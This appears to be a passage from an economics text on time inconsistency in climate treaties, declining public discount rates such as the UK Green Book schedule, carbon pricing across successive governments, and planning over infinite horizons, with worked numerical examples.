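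The gains can be larger when each further cut is worth less than the one before. Suppose the first unit of pollution cuts is worth 100 to the world, and the value of each further unit falls steadily to zero at 100 units. Suppose also that all countries benefit equally and are very patient, and that a country that owes penance cuts as much as it would if nobody else did anything. Full cooperation among 100 countries then gains them about 2,070 in total if a unit costs 0.65, and about 4,800 if it costs 0.99. The formula for the largest lasting treaty gives 102 countries in the first case and 67 in the second, so 100 countries can obtain the smaller gain but not the larger one.

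In the simple example, the limit depends on all the other countries taking part in the punishment. Suppose there are 200 countries and the cost is 10.5, so full cooperation gives each country 189.5. If all the others stopped cutting, each would get only 1 and would want to forgive the offender. But the treaty could require only ten countries to stop for one round. Each of the ten would get 190, slightly more than under full cooperation. The offender would lose 10 in that round after gaining 9.5 from the breach, so the threat works if the discount factor is at least 0.95.

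This treaty is weakly renegotiation-proof because the ten punishing countries would object to forgiving the offender. Farrell and Maskin were not convinced that their definitions suit agreements with more than two parties, since smaller groups can make separate deals. Here the other 189 countries would each lose 10 during the punishment, and they could pay the ten punishers a total of just over 5 to compensate them for forgiving the offender.

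## Climate policy and other plans lasting decades or centuries

Some governments discount distant benefits at a lower rate than near ones, counting the delay from the date of each decision. Suppose a government discounts the next 30 years at 3.5 per cent a year and all later years at 3 per cent. It is considering a sea wall that would cost 100 in year 30 and return 260 in year 60. Today, the government applies the 3 per cent rate to the years between the cost and the benefit, so the wall must return at least 100 × 1.03³⁰ = 243. It therefore plans to build the wall, expecting a gain with a present value of 2.5. In year 30, it applies the 3.5 per cent rate to those same years, so the wall must return at least 100 × 1.035³⁰ = 281. It cancels the wall, which now has a net present value of −7.4.

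This is Strotz's problem applied to public projects, but it affects only some of them. The verdict on a wall differs between the two dates only if the wall earns between 3 and 3.5 per cent a year. This range widens if the discount rate falls further. With a rate of 2.5 per cent after year 75, spending 100 in year 75 is justified by a return in year 105 of at least 210 when judged today, but at least 281 when judged in year 75.

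### Why official rates fall with delay

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that someone who does not know which discount rate is right should average the discount factors, not the rates. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 5 per cent for ever. A benefit of £1,000 in a century is then worth £370 or £8 today, with an average of £189. A constant rate of 1.7 per cent would give the same value. Over one year, the equivalent rate is 3 per cent. The equivalent rate falls as the delay grows because the 5 per cent case contributes almost nothing to the value of distant benefits.

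British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) when they propose significant public spending. The Treasury introduced declining discount rates in the guidance in 2003, and many other governments followed. It last changed its approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, after a review it had commissioned from the economists Freeman and Groom, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). The table compares the Treasury's earlier rates with those the review recommended for standard projects.

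| Years ahead | Rate before October 2026 | Recommended rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| After 125 | Not counted | Separate analysis of each project |

The old headline rate came from a formula named after Frank Ramsey,

r = δ + μg + L.

Here δ is the discount for delay itself, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, μ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and L allows for catastrophes. The Treasury used 0.5 + 1 × 2 + 1 = 3.5 per cent. Freeman and Groom lowered g to 1.5 per cent, raised μ to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5 points because the risk of rare economic disasters makes saving more valuable. This gave 1.875 per cent, which they rounded to 2 after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. They then added 1 point because most public projects pay off least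 when the economy is weak.

The government adopted the 3 per cent headline rate (University of York, 2026). Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and committed to reviewing the rate every five years. At the recommended rates, the sea wall would need to return 210 when judged today and 243 when judged in year 30. A wall returning 260 would now pass at both dates, but one returning 225 would pass today and fail later. Lowering the whole schedule shifts the range of returns at which a project passes today and fails later, but does not narrow it.

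The 125-year limit, which the Treasury introduced in 2018, can also cause reversals. A benefit due in year 130 is ignored today but will count in ten years, when it is 120 years away. The effect is usually small, because at the old rates £1 in year 125 was worth less than 3p today. The limit could matter for projects such as nuclear decommissioning, for which Freeman and Groom recommend a separate analysis.

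A new official discount rate is not in itself a sign of time inconsistency. In September 2026, an opposition politician asked how the change would affect the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands. The government answered that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money, and that only the rate used to calculate their present value had changed (UK Parliament, *Chagos Islands*, 2026). If Britain paid exactly that amount every year, the present value would be about £2.9 billion at the old rates and £3.3 billion at the recommended ones. The rate changed because the Treasury had new evidence, including lower estimates of growth, whereas the sea wall's value changes even if the Treasury has no new evidence and keeps the same table of rates.

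### Whether uncertainty removes the problem

Declining rates need not cause inconsistency if they reflect uncertainty that will be resolved by the time the government acts. Suppose the government is sure that 3.5 per cent is right for the next 30 years. For the following 30 years, it thinks the right rate is equally likely to be 3.5 or 2.57 per cent, depending on how fast the economy is growing by then. The discount factors for that second period are 0.356 and 0.467, and their average, 0.412, corresponds to a constant rate of 3 per cent. So the government uses the same schedule as before, and a wall returning 260 still looks worthwhile today.

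But the best plan is to build the wall only if growth slows. The wall needs to return 214 if growth slows and 281 if it does not. This plan has a present value of 3.8, against 2.5 for building the wall whatever happens. In year 30, the government checks the growth rate and follows the plan. If growth has not slowed, the government may be just as uncertain about the following decades and draw up the same declining schedule again. It will then cancel the wall, as the original plan provided.

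Freeman and Groom justify declining rates in this way. Using British consumption data from 1830 to 2025, they found that ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and short-lived to lower long-term rates much. Only the possibility of lasting changes in growth lowered them substantially, by 0.75 percentage points over a century. Regular reviews let later rates follow actual growth. The inconsistency would return if the Treasury kept applying the same table whatever happened to growth, or if a department approved the wall today based on the average and ignored what it might learn.

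Uncertainty about the ethically right discount rate is harder to resolve, because no future event will settle it. Cao and colleagues note Weitzman's finding that even expert economists disagreed widely about the rate. Suppose half of the experts favour 1 per cent and half favour 5 per cent, and the government averages their discount factors. By today's calculation, the wall must return 161. If the government gives both views equal weight again in year 30, the wall must return 205. To keep the original plan, the government would have to give the 1 per cent view 76 per cent of the weight in year 30. Constantine and Patience's weights change in the same way, but it is harder to explain why an ethical view should gain influence merely because time has passed.

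The government could instead look for a plan that does nearly as well as possible under every plausible set of discount weights. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, proves that such strategies exist in finite games between two opponents whose interests directly conflict, as long as the sets of weights are close enough together. The strategies may have to depend on past payoffs, even when these no longer affect what the players can do, because a player who has so far done well under one set of weights may need to make up for it under the others. For a single planner, Neyman reports, strategies that ignore the past are enough. But a range of discount rates from 1 to 5 per cent may be too wide for any one plan to do well throughout.

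### Carbon prices when no government can bind the next

Cutting emissions can benefit the distant future in a way that saving money cannot. Suppose that emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide today will do 1,000 of damage in a century, that investments earn 4 per cent a year, and that every government discounts the next 30 years at 5 per cent and later years at 1 per cent. At the market return, the damage has a present value of 20, so investing 20 and leaving the proceeds to the people affected might seem better than preventing the emission.

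However, the money would not stay invested. The government in year 99 would rather spend it than wait one more year, because it discounts that year at 5 per cent and the money earns only 4. The government in year 98 foresees this, so it too must choose between spending the money now and letting its successor spend it a year later, and it spends. The same reasoning applies back to the present. If today's government instead uses the money to prevent the emission, later governments cannot reverse that choice by spending the money early. Today's government values the avoided damage at 1,000/(1.05³⁰ × 1.01⁷⁰) = 115, so it should be willing to pay that much to prevent the emission.

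Reyer Gerlagh and Matti Liski analysed this effect in *Consistent Climate Policies* (2018). In their model, successive governments choose savings and emissions, apply higher discount rates to the near future than to the distant future, and cannot bind one another. The equilibrium carbon price is several times the damage discounted at the market return, because the climate's slow response lets each government commit resources to the distant future. They chose functional forms that allow an exact solution, in which past emissions do not change how much later governments want to emit.

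Terrence Iverson and Larry Karp relaxed that assumption in *Carbon Taxes and Climate Commitment with Non-constant Time Preference* (2021). In their model, households decide how much to save and a succession of planners sets the carbon tax. If damage rises faster than the stock of carbon, each tonne that today's planner avoids makes a later tonne less harmful, so later planners emit more. This response lowers the equilibrium tax by 45 per cent compared with a case where planners do not influence one another. In the example above, if later governments emitted a third of a tonne for every tonne avoided today, preventing the emission would be worth about 77 instead of 115, ignoring any benefit from the extra emissions.

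Iverson and Karp also calculated that a planner who could fix climate policy for ever would gain a great deal, but that fixing it for 100 years would add less than 2 per cent to the value of climate policy without commitment. Few institutions could bind governments for even a century, so most of the possible gain is out of reach. The result applies to planners who all have the same preferences and disagree only because they live at different times, so it does not measure the value of protecting a policy from a government with different aims.

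### Steering later governments through technology

A government that cannot bind its successors can still change what they will want to do. In *Technology and Time Inconsistency* (2020), Bård Harstad therefore argues that governments should favour technologies that make later investment more attractive.

The sea wall example shows why. With the 3.5 and 3 per cent rates, the government in year 30 will refuse to spend 100 on a wall that returns 260. If research today could reduce the cost to 92, the wall would need to return only 258, and the later government would build it. Today's government should pay up to 5.4 for that research, because the wall will not be built without it. If it could bind its successor to build the wall anyway, it would pay only up to 2.9, the present value of saving 8 in year 30.

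The reasoning also works in the other direction. Suppose the wall would return 285, so the later government would build it and today's government expects a gain of 6.2. Someone now offers free pumps that would prevent damage worth 10 in year 60 if there were no wall but would add nothing if there were one. With the pumps in place, the wall adds only 275, so the later government does not build it. Today's government then gains only 1.5 instead of 6.2, so it is better off refusing the pumps. The pumps do harm here only because they change the later government's decision, so the example does not imply that governments should neglect protection against climate damage.

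Some technologies are also harder to reverse than the policies that supported them. In 2025, the United States Congress ended or shortened many of the clean-energy tax credits it had passed three years earlier. It could not recover the money already spent on wind farms, which remain cheap to run. A government that wants a lasting influence on energy use may therefore do better to get equipment built early than to promise decades of subsidies.

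### Treaties with an expiry date

Expected renegotiation can discourage countries from investing in clean technology. Suppose that a country can spend 6 on technology that will reduce its cost of cutting emissions over the next decade by 10. If a treaty has already fixed its emissions for that decade, the country keeps the whole saving and invests. If the parties will negotiate new limits after the investment but before the decade begins, the others will ask for larger cuts from a country that can make them cheaply. If the gains are divided equally, the country keeps 5, which is less than the 6 it would spend, so it does not invest.

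Harstad's *Climate Contracts* (2012) examines this problem when countries can agree on emissions but not on investment. Countries invest too little if a treaty is short or close to its end. The best treaty therefore has tighter limits if it is short, and the limits become harder to meet as it nears expiry. Once countries have invested, these limits may be inefficiently strict. But if countries can renegotiate before the treaty expires, they can replace them with efficient limits and still achieve the best possible outcome.

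Renegotiation helps in this case because the old treaty remains in force if talks fail. A country with poor technology would find its limits expensive to meet, which weakens its position in the talks and gives it a reason to invest beforehand. This works only if the parties believe they would have to comply with the old limits. If a country could leave, strict limits would give it less reason to invest and more reason to withdraw.

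Under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, each country proposes its own contribution and submits a new one every five years. Harstad (2022), in *A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining*, studies a game in which all parties make pledges at the same time and must then approve the whole set. If anyone objects, they start again after a delay they would rather avoid. When everyone knows how much delay the others will tolerate, each country can pledge slightly less than the others expect from it in the next round, and they will still accept. In one equilibrium, therefore, every country does only what it would have done alone.

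Uncertainty can improve this outcome, because a country that pledges too little risks an objection. Under some restrictions on strategies, each country then chooses the pledge that maximises the product of all countries' payoffs, each raised to its own exponent. Suppose 11 countries each benefit by 1 from every unit that any of them cuts, and cutting *x* units costs a country x²/2. Acting alone, each would cut 1 unit. If each gives its own payoff an exponent of 1 and every other country's an exponent of 0.3, it pledges 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4 units. The efficient cut is 11 units each. Each country's payoff is 36 under the pledges, compared with 10.5 when they act alone and 60.5 under full cooperation.

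Each country's pledge maximises a different product, so the pledges are generally inefficient even though every country approves them. The exponents in these products are larger when it is harder to predict who would accept a delay, and smaller when the same events affect all countries' patience. They do not depend on the number of countries, so pledges rise when more countries benefit, unlike in Barrett's treaties. But Harstad's bargaining game ends when the countries approve the pledges, whereas Barrett also asked whether countries would keep them.

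Repeated pledging may also discourage investment less than repeated Nash bargaining over everyone's limits. A country with cheaper technology chooses its own new pledge, and if it gives little weight to other countries, it can keep most of the saving. The tradeoff is that the pledges are modest.

### Whether national targets outlast governments

Governments have often dropped their predecessors' climate commitments. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, but a government of a different party announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012, and a new government abolished it two years later. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Both withdrawals and the return followed a change of president.

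A climate target can survive a change of government and even become stricter. In Britain, a Labour government passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, with a target of cutting emissions by 80 per cent by 2050, and a Conservative government raised the target to net zero in 2019. But in October 2025, the Conservatives, by then in opposition, promised to repeal the Act. A target can also outlast policies meant to achieve it. In 2025, Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers but kept its law committing the country to net zero.

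These cases are too few to show how often targets survive. They also provide little evidence about discounting, because most of the governments that abandoned a commitment had different aims from those that made it. A stronger test would be whether governments with the same aims repeatedly postpone costly measures without new information, as the hotel's owners do. Researchers would still have to rule out changes in costs, public opinion and other countries' behaviour.

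### When there is no best plan

Governments could avoid declining rates by not discounting at all, but over an infinite horizon there may then be no best plan. Suppose a fund is worth 1 after one year, 2 after two years and so on, and a society can spend it only once. Without discounting, waiting one more year is always better than spending now, but a society that always waits gets nothing.

The problem also arises when spending can be spread over time. Suppose a society has one unit of a resource that does not grow, and values each year's consumption at its square root. Dividing the resource equally over 100 years gives a total value of 100 × √0.01 = 10, and dividing it over 10,000 years gives 100. A longer period is always better, but as the period grows without limit, each year's share approaches zero. There is therefore no optimal plan whose continuation could later be tested for consistency.

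A final date would solve the problem, but any date is arbitrary, and the plan changes if the date moves. A small discount also works, although the result can depend heavily on its size. With a discount factor of 0.92, the society should spend the fund in year 12. If the only reason to discount is the chance that the society will cease to exist, it should wait about 1,000 years when that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, and about 10,000 years when it is 0.01 per cent.

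Freeman and Groom warn that public appraisal has the same sensitivity to the discount rate, because any error in the rate compounds over time. Using 2.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent cuts the present value of a benefit 125 years away by nearly half, and that of a benefit 300 years away by more than three-quarters. For projects that affect several generations, they recommend that departments also report the undiscounted benefits and costs over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

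Very long plans also depend on the values of people the first planner cannot know. Suppose each year the fund faces a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction and a further 1 per cent chance that a new government will spend it on something the first planner considers worthless. The best time to spend it is then in about 90 years instead of 1,000. This calculation treats every departure from the plan as a loss. But a later government might have learned that the original purpose was mistaken or found a better use for the money, and the first planner would then have reason to want that government to be free to change the plan.
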